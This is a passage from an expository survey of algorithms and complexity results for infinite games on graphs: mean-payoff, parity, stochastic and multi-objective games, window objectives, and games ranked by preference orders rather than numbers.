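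Parity games are also in P, because the weights (−n)ᵖ reduce them to mean-payoff games. So is every Parity-complete problem, including model checking for the modal mu-calculus. Soleymani and Farina list other problems that are equivalent to mean-payoff games and therefore in P, such as deciding whether a system of *tropical* linear inequalities has a solution. In tropical arithmetic, taking the maximum replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication.

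This route is independent of van der Heijden's *Attractors Is All You Need*, which announced a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games in November 2025. Other researchers did not treat the question as settled. Eleven months later, Soleymani and Farina still described parity games as having only quasi-polynomial algorithms, and OpenAI's October release included quasi-polynomial algorithms for them in its Math Collection.

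### Games with random vertices

Lu and colleagues extend their algorithm to games with k random vertices by removing these one at a time. Suppose that at b in the running example a fair coin, instead of Player 2, decides where the token goes, and that λ = 1/2. If we knew the value t of b, we could replace b by a vertex where the game ends with payoff t, which leaves a game without chance. The values at a and c would then be

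val(a) = max(2, 6 + t/2) and val(c) = 3 + t/2,

where 2 is the payoff for looping at a forever. The correct t must also equal the average of the two options at b. Let g(t) be this average minus t. It always decreases as t grows, so the value of b is the only t at which g(t) = 0.

One could approximate this t by binary search, but the number of steps would depend on the length of the numbers. Lu and colleagues instead run the algorithm for the smaller game with t left as an unknown. Whenever the algorithm compares two expressions, they find the value of t at which the outcome changes and test whether the true t is above or below it. Here, the only comparison is whether 6 + t/2 exceeds 2, and the outcome changes at t = −8. With t = −8, val(a) is 2 and val(c) is −1, which gives g(−8) = 7.25. Since g is still positive, the true t is larger than −8, and Player 1 should move to b. The condition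 g(t) = 0 then becomes 5/4 − 3t/4 = 0, so b has the value 5/3. This lies between 4/3 and 2, the payoffs from b when the token always moves to a and when it always moves to c.

Each comparison requires solving the smaller game again, so removing one random vertex roughly squares the running time. After k removals, the number of operations is N raised to a power of order 2ᵏ, where N is the number of vertices and edges plus 2. The algorithm is strongly polynomial for every fixed k, with arbitrary weights and probabilities. Earlier algorithms for mean-payoff games with a fixed number of random vertices were only pseudo-polynomial.

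If the objective is to reach a target, older methods scale better as the number k of random vertices grows. Hugo Gimbert and Florian Horn try every possible ranking of the random vertices by value. When every random vertex is a fair coin toss, Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen and Peter Bro Miltersen's algorithm takes on the order of k · 2ᵏ · (k log k + n) operations. For ten coin tosses and 1,000 vertices, this is about ten million operations, whereas the exponent in the bound of Lu and colleagues would be a multiple of 1,024.

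The bound of Lu and colleagues is no longer polynomial when the number of random vertices is unlimited, but the search method in their algorithm leads to a polynomial-time algorithm. They prove that this method approximates a fixed point of any map on a cube that is nonexpansive in the maximum norm, in time polynomial in the number of coordinates and digits of accuracy. The month before, Soleymani and Farina had called this a central open problem and noted that a polynomial-time solution would settle the complexity of simple stochastic games. Random vertices fit into this framework because averaging never increases the largest difference between corresponding entries of two lists. A discount factor λ very close to 1 also keeps the running time polynomial, since the running time depends on the number of digits of 1/(1 − λ), not on its size.

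Simple stochastic games are therefore in P. By the known equivalences, so are parity, mean-payoff and discounted games with any number of random vertices. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in such games among that month's advances. For Shapley's original games, in which the players move simultaneously, the same search computes the values to any given number of digits in polynomial time.

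Neither method is strongly polynomial when the number of random vertices is unlimited, because the exponent 2ᵏ grows with that number and the fixed-point search takes more steps when the weights and probabilities have more digits. A one-player discounted game with random vertices is a linear program, so OpenAI's linear-programming algorithm solves it in strongly polynomial time, but no similarly compact linear program is available for two players.

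## Several payoffs at once

A designer often has several numerical requirements for one system. *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a computer that should respond quickly and use little power. In the corresponding game, each edge carries a vector of k weights, one for each requirement, and the threshold is also a vector. Player 1 has to keep every coordinate of the mean payoff at or above its bound.

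### From a value to a frontier

Suppose that in the running example the loop at a also earns 1 unit of a second payoff, and every other edge earns 0 of it. From a, Player 1 can guarantee the vector (1, 1) by looping forever, or (3/2, 0) by always moving to b. Neither vector is better in both coordinates, so there is no single best guarantee. Player 1 cannot guarantee (3/2, 1), or even (5/4, 1/2). To guarantee a positive amount of the second payoff, Player 1 must stay on the loop, because after a single move to b, Player 2 can alternate between b and c forever.

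A vector is *achievable* if Player 1 has a strategy that guarantees it. The *frontier* consists of the achievable vectors in which no coordinate can rise unless another falls. The frontier replaces the value, and the threshold problem is to decide whether a given vector lies on or below it. In this example, the frontier from vertex a has two points, (1, 1) and (3/2, 0).

Without an opponent, Player 1 can often mix cycles to balance the payoffs. In an example from Velner and colleagues, Player 1 owns both vertices, s and t. The loop at s has weight (2, 0), the loop at t has weight (0, 2), and the edges between them have weight (0, 0). To get (1, 1), Player 1 has to divide the time equally between the two loops, but each crossing adds nothing to either payoff. If Player 1 takes each loop nine times before crossing, 18 of every 20 moves are on loops, and both averages are 0.9. Taking each loop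 99 times raises both averages to 0.99. A finite-memory strategy ends up repeating one cycle forever, and that cycle either stays on one loop or includes crossings, so no such strategy reaches (1, 1).

With infinite memory, Player 1 can take each loop once, then each loop twice, then each three times, and so on. Crossings between the loops become rarer, so both averages converge to 1. No strategy can do better in both coordinates, since the two payoffs from each move add up to at most 2. With the limit inferior, the frontier is the line segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2).

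With the limit superior, Player 1 can achieve (2, 2). The n-th stay at a vertex lasts n times as long as the whole play before it, so at the end of that stay the matching average is at least 2n/(n + 1), or 1.98 for n = 99. Both averages therefore keep returning close to 2, but never at the same time. On the same play both limits inferior are 0, because each average falls towards 0 while the token is at the other vertex. The two definitions therefore give different frontiers here, although they gave the same value for a single mean payoff.

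### Thresholds for the limit inferior

Player 2 never needs memory against limit-inferior thresholds. We can assume that the threshold is 0 in every coordinate by rescaling and shifting the weights. Player 2 loses a play if every average has a limit inferior of at least 0. If two plays have this property, so does any interleaving of them, because its running totals are sums of theirs. The edge-removal argument for parity games therefore works for Player 2. It fails for Player 1, because staying at s forever and staying at t forever both fall short of (1, 1), while a mixture of the two reaches it.

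A positional strategy of Player 2 is thus a certificate for a no answer. Once it is fixed, only Player 1 has choices, and linear programming can find out whether any of them succeeds. In each strongly connected component that the token can reach, the checker looks for a number xₑ ≥ 0 for each edge e, which represents how often Player 1 uses that edge, such that

- at every vertex, the numbers on the incoming edges have the same sum as those on the outgoing edges;
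- in every coordinate, the weights multiplied by these numbers have a sum of at least 0;
- all the numbers together add up to at least 1.

A solution describes a collection of cycles whose combined weight is nonnegative in every coordinate. The cycles need not touch. In each round, Player 1 repeats every cycle the prescribed number of times, multiplied by a factor that grows from round to round, and travels from one cycle to the next. The travel therefore affects the averages less and less. For the threshold (1, 1) in the two-vertex game, the shifted loops have weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the crossings have weight (−1, −1). Setting xₑ to 1/2 on each loop and 0 on the crossings solves the system. If no component has a solution, Velner and colleagues show that on every long path at least one average lies below some fixed negative number, so Player 2's strategy wins.

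The linear program also shows the shape of the set of achievable vectors. Against one positional strategy of Player 2, each component gives a convex polyhedron, and Player 1 can choose among the components. A vector is achievable if it is achievable against each of Player 2's finitely many positional strategies. The set is therefore a finite union of convex polyhedra, but it need not be convex. In the running example, if Player 2 always moves from b to a, Player 1 can mix (1, 1) with (2, 0). If Player 2 always moves from b to c, Player 1 must choose between (1, 1) and (3/2, 0), which rules out the mixtures.

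The certificates place the threshold problem in coNP. To show that it is also coNP-hard, Velner and colleagues use the clause game for Rabin objectives with the players' roles swapped, so that Player 1 names the clauses and Player 2 picks the literals. Each literal has its own coordinate, and picking a literal earns 1 in its coordinate and −1 in the coordinate of its negation.

If some assignment makes the formula true, Player 2 wins by always answering with true literals, because the negation of a frequently chosen literal then has a negative average. Otherwise, every positional strategy of Player 2 answers x in some clause and not-x in another, and Player 1 can alternate between these two clauses so that the gains and losses cancel. Player 1 therefore wins exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The game uses only the weights −1, 0 and 1, so unless P equals NP, the problem has no pseudo-polynomial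 algorithm when the number of coordinates is part of the input.

### Finite memory and several resources

No real controller can count ever longer stays, so designers are often more interested in what finite memory can achieve. Deciding whether a finite-memory strategy can meet the threshold 0 in every coordinate is equivalent to solving a *multi-energy* game, an energy game with k resources instead of one. Such a strategy needs only a finite credit, by the same argument about cycles as for a single resource.

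If Player 1 can keep all resources from running out, she can do so with finite memory. By Dickson's lemma, any infinite sequence of vectors of natural numbers contains a vector that is at most some later one in every coordinate. On every play, the token therefore eventually returns to a vertex with at least as much of each resource as on an earlier visit. Player 1 can then continue as if the earlier visit had just taken place. Such a return always happens after finitely many moves, so a finite table of instructions is enough.

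If Player 2 can win whatever credit Player 1 starts with, Player 2 again needs no memory to do so. Suppose that one credit is enough for Player 1 if Player 2 always goes left at some vertex, and another is enough if Player 2 always goes right. Then their sum is enough if Player 2 switches between the two, since Player 1 can keep a separate account for each. But Player 2 may need memory to win against one particular starting credit. In an example from Velner and colleagues, Player 1 survives with credit (2, 0) against every positional strategy. With memory, Player 2 can go right first, which leaves Player 1 with (1, 1), and then win by going left. With (2, 1) or (3, 0), Player 1 survives against every strategy.

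To check a positional strategy of Player 2, the algorithm now looks for cycles that join into a single closed walk whose total weight has no negative coordinate. In the two-vertex game, any closed walk through both vertices includes crossings of weight (−1, −1), so (1, 1) fails the test. This check also takes polynomial time, and the clause game still proves hardness without change, so the problem is coNP-complete for finite-memory strategies too. The best earlier algorithm needed exponential space.

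If a vector is achievable, then for every ε > 0 Player 1 has a finite-memory strategy that guarantees a payoff at most ε below it in each coordinate, as the averages of 0.99 illustrate. Positional strategies are much weaker, since with one, Player 1 could not alternate between the two loops. Deciding whether Player 1 has a winning positional strategy is NP-complete, even with two coordinates and all weights in {−1, 0, 1}.

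### Thresholds for the limit superior

The limit superior makes the problem easier, because Player 1 can deal with one coordinate at a time. If Player 1 can meet each bound separately from every vertex, Player 1 can meet them all together. Player 1 follows a strategy for one coordinate until that coordinate's average is within ε of its bound, then moves on to the next, and halves ε after each full round. Each phase lasts long enough to outweigh the earlier ones. Each strategy has to work from every vertex because the token could be anywhere when a phase ends.

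Velner and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that solves an ordinary mean-payoff game for each coordinate, deletes any region where Player 2 wins one of these games, and repeats on the rest. When nothing more can be deleted, Player 1 wins from all remaining vertices. With n vertices and k coordinates, the algorithm makes on the order of k · n calls to a one-dimensional solver.

Suppose the threshold is (1, 1) in the running example with the second payoff. Player 1 can get 3/2 in the first coordinate from every vertex, but Player 2 wins the second coordinate from b and c by alternating between them. After the algorithm deletes these two vertices, only a and its loop remain. The loop gives (1, 1), so Player 1 wins from a. If the threshold is (5/4, 1/2) instead, the algorithm deletes b and c in the same way. It then deletes a too, because the loop gives only 1 in the first coordinate, which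 is less than 5/4, so Player 1 doesn't win from any vertex.

The calls put the problem in NP and coNP, and Velner and colleagues noted that a polynomial-time algorithm for one coordinate would give one for several. Lu and colleagues have since found such an algorithm, so the threshold problem for limits superior is in P. Their result does not help in the same way with limits inferior or finite-memory strategies, where the difficulty comes from conflicts between coordinates rather than from solving any one of them.

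If some coordinates use the limit inferior and others the limit superior, the problem is again coNP-complete. A single coordinate with a limit superior gives Player 1 no advantage. In the two-vertex game, whenever the second average is close to y, the first is at most about 2 − y. So if the first average must always stay high, the second can never be high.

### Where decidability ends

In all these problems, Player 1 has to satisfy a list of lower bounds. A more flexible specification might require that the first payoff be at least 9 or the second at most 9, and that the third be negative. Velner (2014) proves in *Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Games are Undecidable* that no algorithm can decide the winner for all such Boolean combinations of mean-payoff conditions. The problem remains decidable if every condition is a lower bound on a limit inferior and the conditions are joined only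 by "and" and "or". An upper bound on a limit inferior is equivalent to a lower bound on the limit superior of the negated weights, so a formula with both kinds of bound can mix the two limits.

The answer changes again if Player 1 may use only finite memory. *Finite-Memory Strategy Synthesis for Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2012) considers payoffs built from several mean payoffs by maximum, minimum, sum and change of sign. The best value that Player 1 can approach is computable. But deciding whether Player 1 can guarantee a given threshold is equivalent to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals, which is to decide whether a polynomial equation has a rational solution. Whether any algorithm can do this was a famous open problem at the time.

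The *total payoff* is the sum of all weights along the play or, if the running total does not converge, again its limit inferior or limit superior. With one coordinate, total-payoff games resemble mean-payoff games, and both players have positional winning strategies. With five coordinates, the threshold problem is undecidable, even when the objective is just a list of lower bounds. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013) prove this in *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* by a short reduction from the halting problem for *two-counter machines*. Such a machine runs a program that can add 1 to either of two counters, subtract 1, and test whether a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine of this kind ever halts.

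In the game, Player 1 runs the program and Player 2 watches for mistakes. If the counters hold v₁ and v₂ after r steps, the running totals are v₁, −v₁, v₂, −v₂ and −r. Every total must end up at 0 or more. The first counter works as follows, and the second works the same way.

| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| The program adds 1 to the counter | (1, −1, 0, 0, −1) |
| The program subtracts 1 from the counter | (−1, 1, 0, 0, −1) |
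| Player 2 objects that the counter is negative | loop (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) forever |
| Player 2 objects that the counter was not zero | loop (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) forever |
| The program halts | loop (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) forever |

Suppose the first counter holds 3 and Player 1 pretends it is zero. If Player 2 objects, the second total stays at −3 forever while the others grow, so Player 1 loses. If the counter was zero, the second total stays at 0 and Player 1 wins, so Player 2 gains nothing from a false objection. Player 1 therefore has to run the program honestly. The program can be made to halt only when both counters are zero. If it halts, the last loop raises the fifth total above 0 and Player 1 wins. If it never halts, the fifth total keeps falling and Player 1 loses. Player 1 thus wins exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm for the game would solve the halting problem.

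This proof does not work for mean payoffs, because a total that stays at −3 has an average of 0 in the limit. Velner's construction therefore makes the totals that represent a counter proportional to the length of the play. After each objection, the players go through a reset phase long enough to outweigh the earlier part of the play, and the program restarts. The objective contains conditions of the form "these averages have limits inferior of at least 0, or a guard average has a limit superior of at least 0". If Player 1 cheats, Player 2 can push one of the ordinary averages below 0 while the guard is still negative, and can repeat this after every reset. If Player 1 is honest, the guard has recovered by the time an ordinary average becomes negative. Player 1 wins exactly when the machine does not halt.

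### Window objectives

Chatterjee and colleagues propose *window objectives* as a stricter but more manageable substitute for mean payoff and total payoff. Under mean payoff, a play can stay below the threshold for any length of time if it makes up for this later. A window objective sets a limit of l moves. From some point onwards, for every position and every coordinate, some stretch of at most l moves starting at that position must average at least the threshold in that coordinate.

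In the running example with its original single payoff, Player 1 can meet the threshold 3/2 with l = 2 by always moving from a to b. Moves from a and c then earn 6 and 3, so each meets the threshold on its own. Moves from b earn −2 or 0, but averaged with the next move they give 2 or 3/2. With l = 1, Player 1 fails because neither edge from b earns at least 3/2.

A strategy that satisfies a window objective also guarantees the corresponding mean payoff. The converse can fail when the mean payoff equals the threshold. Suppose an edge of weight −1 leads to a vertex of Player 2, who can take a loop of weight 0 any number of times before returning along an edge of weight 1. The mean payoff is always 0, but if Player 2 loops once on the first visit, twice on the second, and so on, no fixed window length l is large enough. In a game with one payoff, if Player 1 can guarantee an average strictly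 above the threshold, some window length always works.

For a fixed l, a finite automaton can check the objective, so the product construction for omega-regular objectives applies and even Boolean combinations of window conditions are decidable. With a single payoff, the automaton only has to follow the oldest stretch still below the threshold. When this stretch recovers, any that began later have recovered too, since the part of the oldest stretch that came before them was below the threshold. Chatterjee and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the graph, the number of digits in the weights, and l.

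With several payoffs, the automaton has to follow one stretch per coordinate, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. The problem is then complete for exponential time, even with two coordinates if the weights are arbitrary. It becomes harder if l is not given and Player 1 only has to ensure that some finite l works for the play. For one payoff, this version is in NP and coNP and at least as hard as solving mean-payoff games. For several payoffs, no algorithm has a primitive recursive running time, a class of bounds that includes towers of exponentials of any fixed height. The substitute is therefore useful mainly when the designer can say in advance how long a recovery may take.

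### Mean payoff combined with parity

Mean-payoff parity games add a parity objective to a mean-payoff threshold. In the running example, Player 1 can win the parity objective only by looping at a. The best combined payoff from a is therefore 1 instead of 3/2, and Player 1 cannot guarantee any finite threshold from b or c.

Player 1 may need infinite memory for the same reason as in the two-vertex game. If only the first coordinate counts, the loop at s earns 2 and every other edge earns 0. If s has priority 1 and t has priority 2, the parity objective requires infinitely many visits to t, and each visit takes two moves that earn 0. If Player 1 takes the loop at s 98 times between visits, the average is 1.96. If Player 1 stays at s longer each time, the average converges to 2 and the token still visits t infinitely often. A finite-memory strategy must either return to t at regular intervals,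 which keeps the average below 2, or stop visiting t and lose.

Player 2 has an optimal positional strategy in every such game, and this strategy is a short certificate when the answer is no. The checker fixes the strategy. Then, for each even priority p, it deletes the vertices of higher priority and looks for a reachable strongly connected component that contains both a vertex of priority p and a cycle whose average reaches the threshold. If there is one, Player 1 can defeat the strategy by alternating between the cycle and the vertex, staying on the cycle longer each time. The threshold problem is therefore in coNP, and Krishnendu Chatterjee and Laurent Doyen proved in 2012 that it is also in NP.

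Zielonka's algorithm for parity games extends to this objective. When the largest priority is even, Player 1 wins from every vertex only if two conditions hold. First, as in parity games, Player 1 must win everywhere in the game that remains after deleting the attractor to the largest priority. Second, Player 1 must be able to reach the mean-payoff threshold from every vertex of the full game if priorities are ignored. If both hold, Player 1 can combine the strategies by playing for the mean payoff during longer and longer phases between visits to the largest priority.

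The recursion again makes the running time exponential in the number d of priorities. *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* reduced the bound for the threshold problem from O(nᵈ⁺¹ · m · W) to O(nᵈ⁻¹ · m · W), where W is again the largest absolute weight. A year later, *A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for solving mean-payoff parity games* (Daviaud, Jurdziński and Lazić, 2018) replaced the exponential factor with a quasi-polynomial one, but the factor that depends on the weights is still pseudo-polynomial.

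The factor W comes entirely from the ordinary mean-payoff games that the recursive algorithm solves as subproblems. If it solves them with the algorithm of Lu and colleagues, the number of operations no longer depends on the weights, and the threshold problem takes polynomial time for every fixed number of priorities.

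## Rankings of outcomes without numbers

A designer may know which of two outcomes is better without being able to put a number on either. Le Roux and Pauly (2016), in *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games*, give the example of a program that crashes, which is bad but better than one that erases the hard drive. A *preference relation* records such judgements as the set of pairs of plays (x, y) for which Player 1 finds y at least as good as x, written x ≼ y. Player 2 has the opposite preferences. The threshold is now a play x, and the threshold problem is to decide whether Player 1 has a strategy that guarantees a play y with x ≼ y.

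### Total preorders

For plays x and y, x ≼ y means that y is at least as good as x. The relation ≼ is a *preorder* if every play is at least as good as itself, and if x ≼ y and y ≼ z imply x ≼ z. It is *total* if, of any two plays, at least one is at least as good as the other. Two plays tie if each is at least as good as the other, and the plays that tie with one another form a *class*. Suppose that in the running example Player 1 wants as many vertices as possible to recur. The resulting total preorder has three classes, which contain the plays with one, two and three recurring vertices. A play in which only a and b recur ties with one in which only b and c recur.

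As with a numerical payoff, fixing a threshold x gives a win-or-lose game, in which Player 1's objective is the set of plays y with x ≼ y. If this set is Borel, then by Martin's theorem either Player 1 can guarantee a play at least as good as x, or Player 2 can guarantee a play that is not. If the ranking is a total preorder, such a play is worse than x.

If there are finitely many classes, there is a highest class C for which Player 1 can guarantee C or better, since every play is in the lowest class or better. Player 1 cannot guarantee the next class up, so Player 2 can keep the play in C or below. If both players use these strategies, the play ends up in C, which takes the place of the value. In the running example, C is the class with two recurring vertices. Player 1 makes b recur together with a or c by always moving from a to b, and Player 2 prevents all three vertices from recurring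 by always moving from b to c. With m classes, binary search finds C after about log m threshold questions.

With infinitely many classes, there may be no best one. For example, at the earlier vertex with a loop and an exit, Player 1 might prefer to leave as late as possible but like never leaving least of all. Player 1 can then meet any threshold by waiting long enough, but no single strategy meets them all. When the payoff was n/(n + 1), the value could still be defined as the limit, 1. With only a ranking, there is no such limit to use, which is one reason why Bruyère and colleagues (2026) define the value as a set of plays.

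### When some outcomes cannot be compared

Suppose Player 2 owns the start vertex s, from which edges lead to two targets, t₁ and t₂. The only edge out of each target is a loop, so the token stays there forever. Player 1 considers a play y at least as good as a play x if y visits every target that x visits. This ranking is a preorder but not a total one, because neither the play to t₁ nor the play to t₂ is at least as good as the other.

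If the threshold is the play to t₁, Player 1 cannot guarantee a play at least as good, because Player 2 can move to t₂. The game is still determined, since moving to t₂ is a winning strategy for Player 2. But the resulting play is incomparable with the threshold rather than worse than it. A worse play would have to avoid both targets, and Player 2 cannot force that.

"At least as good as x" and "not worse than x" are therefore different requirements when the order is partial, and here Player 1 can meet the second but not the first. Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015) note in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* that the same distinction produces two notions of Nash equilibrium. One requires that no deviation makes the deviating player better off, and the other requires that every deviation leads to an outcome that is worse or equivalent for that player. The two notions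 coincide for total preorders.

A threshold under inclusion can also understate what Player 1 is sure to get. Every play from s visits a target, but no threshold under inclusion expresses "t₁ or t₂". Bruyère, Hautem and Raskin (2017), in *Parameterized complexity of games with monotonically ordered ω-regular objectives*, consider essentially the same game with a ranking in which t₁ matters more than t₂. The play to t₂ is then the worse of the two, so Player 1 can guarantee an outcome at least that good, even though Player 1 cannot force a visit to t₁ specifically or to t₂ specifically.

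If Player 1 owns s instead, Player 1 can meet the threshold t₁ by moving to t₁ and the threshold t₂ by moving to t₂, but no single strategy meets both. The two guarantees are maximal, like two points on the frontier of a game with several payoffs.

### Several goals and an order on them

Bouyer and colleagues study rankings built from n goals, either all reachability objectives or all Büchi objectives. Each play gives a string of n bits showing which goals it meets, and the player ranks these strings. In the running example, let the first goal be that a recurs, the second that b recurs and the third that c recurs.

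| Order | y is at least as good as x if | Best guarantee from a |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | y meets every goal that x meets | goal 1 or goal 2, no single best |
| Counting | y meets at least as many goals as x | two goals |
| Maximise | the highest-numbered goal that y meets is at least as high as that of x | goal 2 |
| Lexicographic | both meet the same goals, or y meets the first goal on which they differ | 100 |

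The lexicographic order gives absolute priority to goal 1, so under it Player 1 loops and gets 100. Under the counting and maximise orders, Player 1 always moves to b. This strategy always achieves two goals, but under inclusion it guarantees only goal 2, because Player 2 decides whether a or c is the other vertex visited infinitely often.

The most general orders in this framework are defined by *Boolean circuits*, networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. The circuit takes the bit strings of x and y as input and outputs 1 if y is at least as good as x. Every preorder on bit strings has such a circuit, though it may be exponentially large. All four orders in the table are *monotonic*, meaning that meeting additional goals never makes a play worse.

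Bouyer and colleagues call the threshold problem the value problem. Its complexity depends on both the order and the type of goal.

| Order | Büchi goals | Reachability goals |
|---|---|---|
| At least one goal; maximise | P-complete | P-complete |
| All goals; inclusion; lexicographic | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Counting | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Monotonic circuit | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
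| Arbitrary circuit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The players in these games may move simultaneously, but this makes no difference to the value problem. Player 1's strategy is deterministic and has to work against every reply, so Player 1 loses nothing by announcing each move first.

Reachability goals are harder than Büchi goals because the players may have to remember which targets the token has already visited. The standard algorithm makes one copy of the arena for each set of visited targets, or 1,024 copies for ten goals, and solves an ordinary reachability game on the enlarged arena. With Büchi goals, Player 1 can visit the targets in rotation and only has to remember which is next. The "at least one goal" and "maximise" orderings avoid the problem, since Player 1 then meets a threshold by reaching any one of certain targets.

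### Why counting is harder than lexicographic order

For a monotonic order, each threshold corresponds to a list of minimal sets of goals, and Player 1 must meet every goal in at least one set. Bruyère, Hautem and Raskin use this to turn the threshold problem into a single game whose objective is a union of intersections. For example, with seven goals, a play reaches the lexicographic threshold 0010100 if it meets goal 1, goal 2, both goals 3 and 4, or both goals 3 and 5. A lexicographic threshold on n goals needs at most n such sets. But if outcomes are ranked by the number of goals met, a threshold of ten goals out of twenty gives 184,756 sets.

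A short list is not enough by itself, because games whose objective is a union of intersections of Büchi objectives are coNP-complete. But the lexicographic condition also has a short form as an intersection of unions. The threshold 0010100 requires that

- goal 1, 2 or 3 holds, and
- goal 1, 2, 4 or 5 holds.

For each 1 in the threshold, the play must infinitely often visit the target of the goal at that position or of an earlier goal whose threshold bit is 0. Each of these conditions is a single Büchi objective, because it requires infinitely many visits to a union of targets. If a play falls short of the threshold, the first bit on which they differ is 1 in the threshold and 0 in the play, so the play fails the condition for that bit. Player 1 can satisfy several Büchi objectives by pursuing them in rotation, and the problem is in P.

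Counting has no such short form, but for Büchi goals its threshold problem is still in coNP, as is that of every order given by a monotonic circuit. If two plays reach the threshold, any interleaving of them meets all the goals of both, so it reaches the threshold too. The edge-removal argument for parity games therefore shows that Player 2 needs no memory, and a positional strategy of Player 2 certifies a no answer. Once the checker fixes this strategy, Player 1 can meet the most goals by visiting every vertex of some strongly connected component infinitely often, so the checker only needs to evaluate the circuit once for each component.

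The lexicographic order loses its advantage with parity goals. For the threshold 0011, Player 1 must meet goal 1 or goal 2, or else both goal 3 and goal 4. Any union of a Rabin objective (a disjunction of parity conditions) and a Streett objective (a conjunction of them) has this form. Solving games with such unions is PSPACE-complete, and so is the lexicographic threshold problem for parity goals. However, the number of goals is usually small, and for every monotonic order, Bruyère and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the graph, with an exponent that does not depend on the number of goals or priorities.

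### From winning strategies to optimal ones

A player who can win each threshold game separately may have no single strategy that is optimal for the ranking. Le Roux and Pauly give conditions under which finite-memory winning strategies combine into an optimal one. They assume that each preference is a *strict weak order*, which is the strict part of a total preorder.

Suppose that for each threshold Player 1 can meet, some strategy with m bits of memory meets it. A game with n vertices has at most N^N such strategies, where N = n · 2ᵐ. For three vertices and one bit, this is 46,656. Because the order is total, the sets of thresholds that these strategies meet are nested. There are finitely many strategies, so one of them meets every threshold that any of the others meets, and it is therefore optimal. The argument fails for the two targets ordered by inclusion with Player 1 at s, because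 the sets are not nested.

It also fails if the memory needed grows with the threshold, as it can in mean-payoff parity games. Le Roux and Pauly avoid this by dividing the payoffs into blocks of width ε and treating payoffs in the same block as equal. Only finitely many thresholds then matter in any one game, and Player 1 has a finite-memory strategy that is optimal up to ε.

The same approach produces finite-memory Nash equilibria in games with any number of players, whose preferences may be of different kinds. Each player follows a strategy that is optimal against a coalition of all the others. If one player deviates, the others form that coalition and ensure that the deviator does not gain. The strategies must therefore be optimal after every possible opening, not just at the start, so Le Roux and Pauly require the bound on memory to hold after every opening and add two conditions.

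The first is that a finite automaton can read the moves so far and tell whether a given finite-memory strategy is still optimal. Suppose an opponent keeps the token for n moves before Player 1 chooses 0 or 1. Player 1 prefers longer delays, and among plays with the same delay prefers 0 if n is a square and 1 otherwise. At the start, a positional strategy is optimal, because it only has to choose correctly for the shortest delay. But to choose correctly after every delay, Player 1 would have to recognise squares, which no finite automaton can do.

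The second condition is that if each added detour before the same ending improves a play, then taking detours forever must be better than taking none. The ranking for the loop and the exit violates this condition, because each extra turn of the loop improves the play but staying in the loop forever is the worst result. A ranking with finitely many classes always satisfies the condition, because a play can improve only finitely many times.

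### Lexicographic mean payoff

A lexicographic order can also rank numerical payoffs. In *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) consider an arbiter that gives two clients access to a shared resource, one at a time. Prompt replies to Client 1 matter most, and prompt replies to Client 2 only break ties. If both clients make a request every second step, serving Client 1 first gives the average payoffs (1, 1/2) and serving Client 2 first gives (1/2, 1). The lexicographic order prefers the first schedule, although both have the same sum of averages. They prove that both players have optimal positional strategies in such games, and that the threshold problem is in NP and coNP.

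In the running example with a second payoff of 1 for the loop at a, the frontier from a consisted of (1, 1) and (3/2, 0). A lexicographic order ranks (3/2, 0) higher if the first payoff has priority and (1, 1) higher if the second does.

Combining the two payoffs into one, for instance by multiplying the first by 7 and adding the second, preserves the lexicographic order for cycles without repeated vertices, but not for all plays. The three cycles have the averages (1, 1), (3/2, 0) and (2, 0), which become 8, 10.5 and 14, in the right order. Different first averages of such cycles are at least 1/6 apart, and 7 times this gap is larger than any difference in the second payoff. Other plays can have first averages that are much closer. A play that makes half its moves on the loop and half on the cycle through a and b averages (1.5, 0.5), which becomes 11. A play that makes 2 per cent of its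 moves on the cycle through a and b and the rest on the cycle through b and c averages (1.51, 0), which is higher in the lexicographic order but becomes only 10.57.

Neither a larger factor nor any other formula solves the problem. Le Roux and Pauly prove this even for a yes-or-no second criterion, such as whether the token ever reaches a target. Suppose that every mean payoff x between 0 and 1 can occur both with and without a visit to the target, and that some real-valued payoff f reproduces the lexicographic order. For each x, f must be larger with the visit than without it, so there is a rational number between the two values. These rational numbers are different for different x, because a higher mean payoff without the visit still ranks above a lower one with it. But there are uncountably many x and only countably many rational numbers, so no such f exists.

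Simple strategies are nevertheless enough in the threshold games for this ranking. To do at least as well as "mean payoff x and target reached", Player 1 must either average more than x, or average x and reach the target. Le Roux and Pauly show that if Player 1 can do this, one bit of memory is enough. The bit records whether Player 1 is still heading for the target or already playing for the average. Otherwise, Player 2 has a positional winning strategy. The memory does not grow with the threshold, so Player 1 has an optimal finite-memory strategy even though no real-valued payoff represents the ranking.

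In the running example with target c, Player 1 can guarantee "3/2 and target reached" from a by always moving to b. If Player 2 ever moves to c, the token reaches the target and the average is at least 3/2. Otherwise, the average is 2. With target a and the token starting at b, Player 1 can guarantee only "3/2 and target not reached", because Player 2 can always move to c.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

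Every relation so far has been transitive, but Bruyère and colleagues point out that preferences based on several criteria, such as cost, performance and reliability, need not be. Suppose three designs x, y and z rank as follows.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | x | y | z |
| Performance | y | z | x |
| Reliability | z | x | y |

A designer compares three designs, x, y and z, on cost, reliability and performance, and prefers whichever of two designs is better on most of these criteria. The designer may then prefer x to y because of cost and reliability, y to z because of cost and performance, and z to x because of performance and reliability. Each comparison is reasonable, but together they form a cycle.

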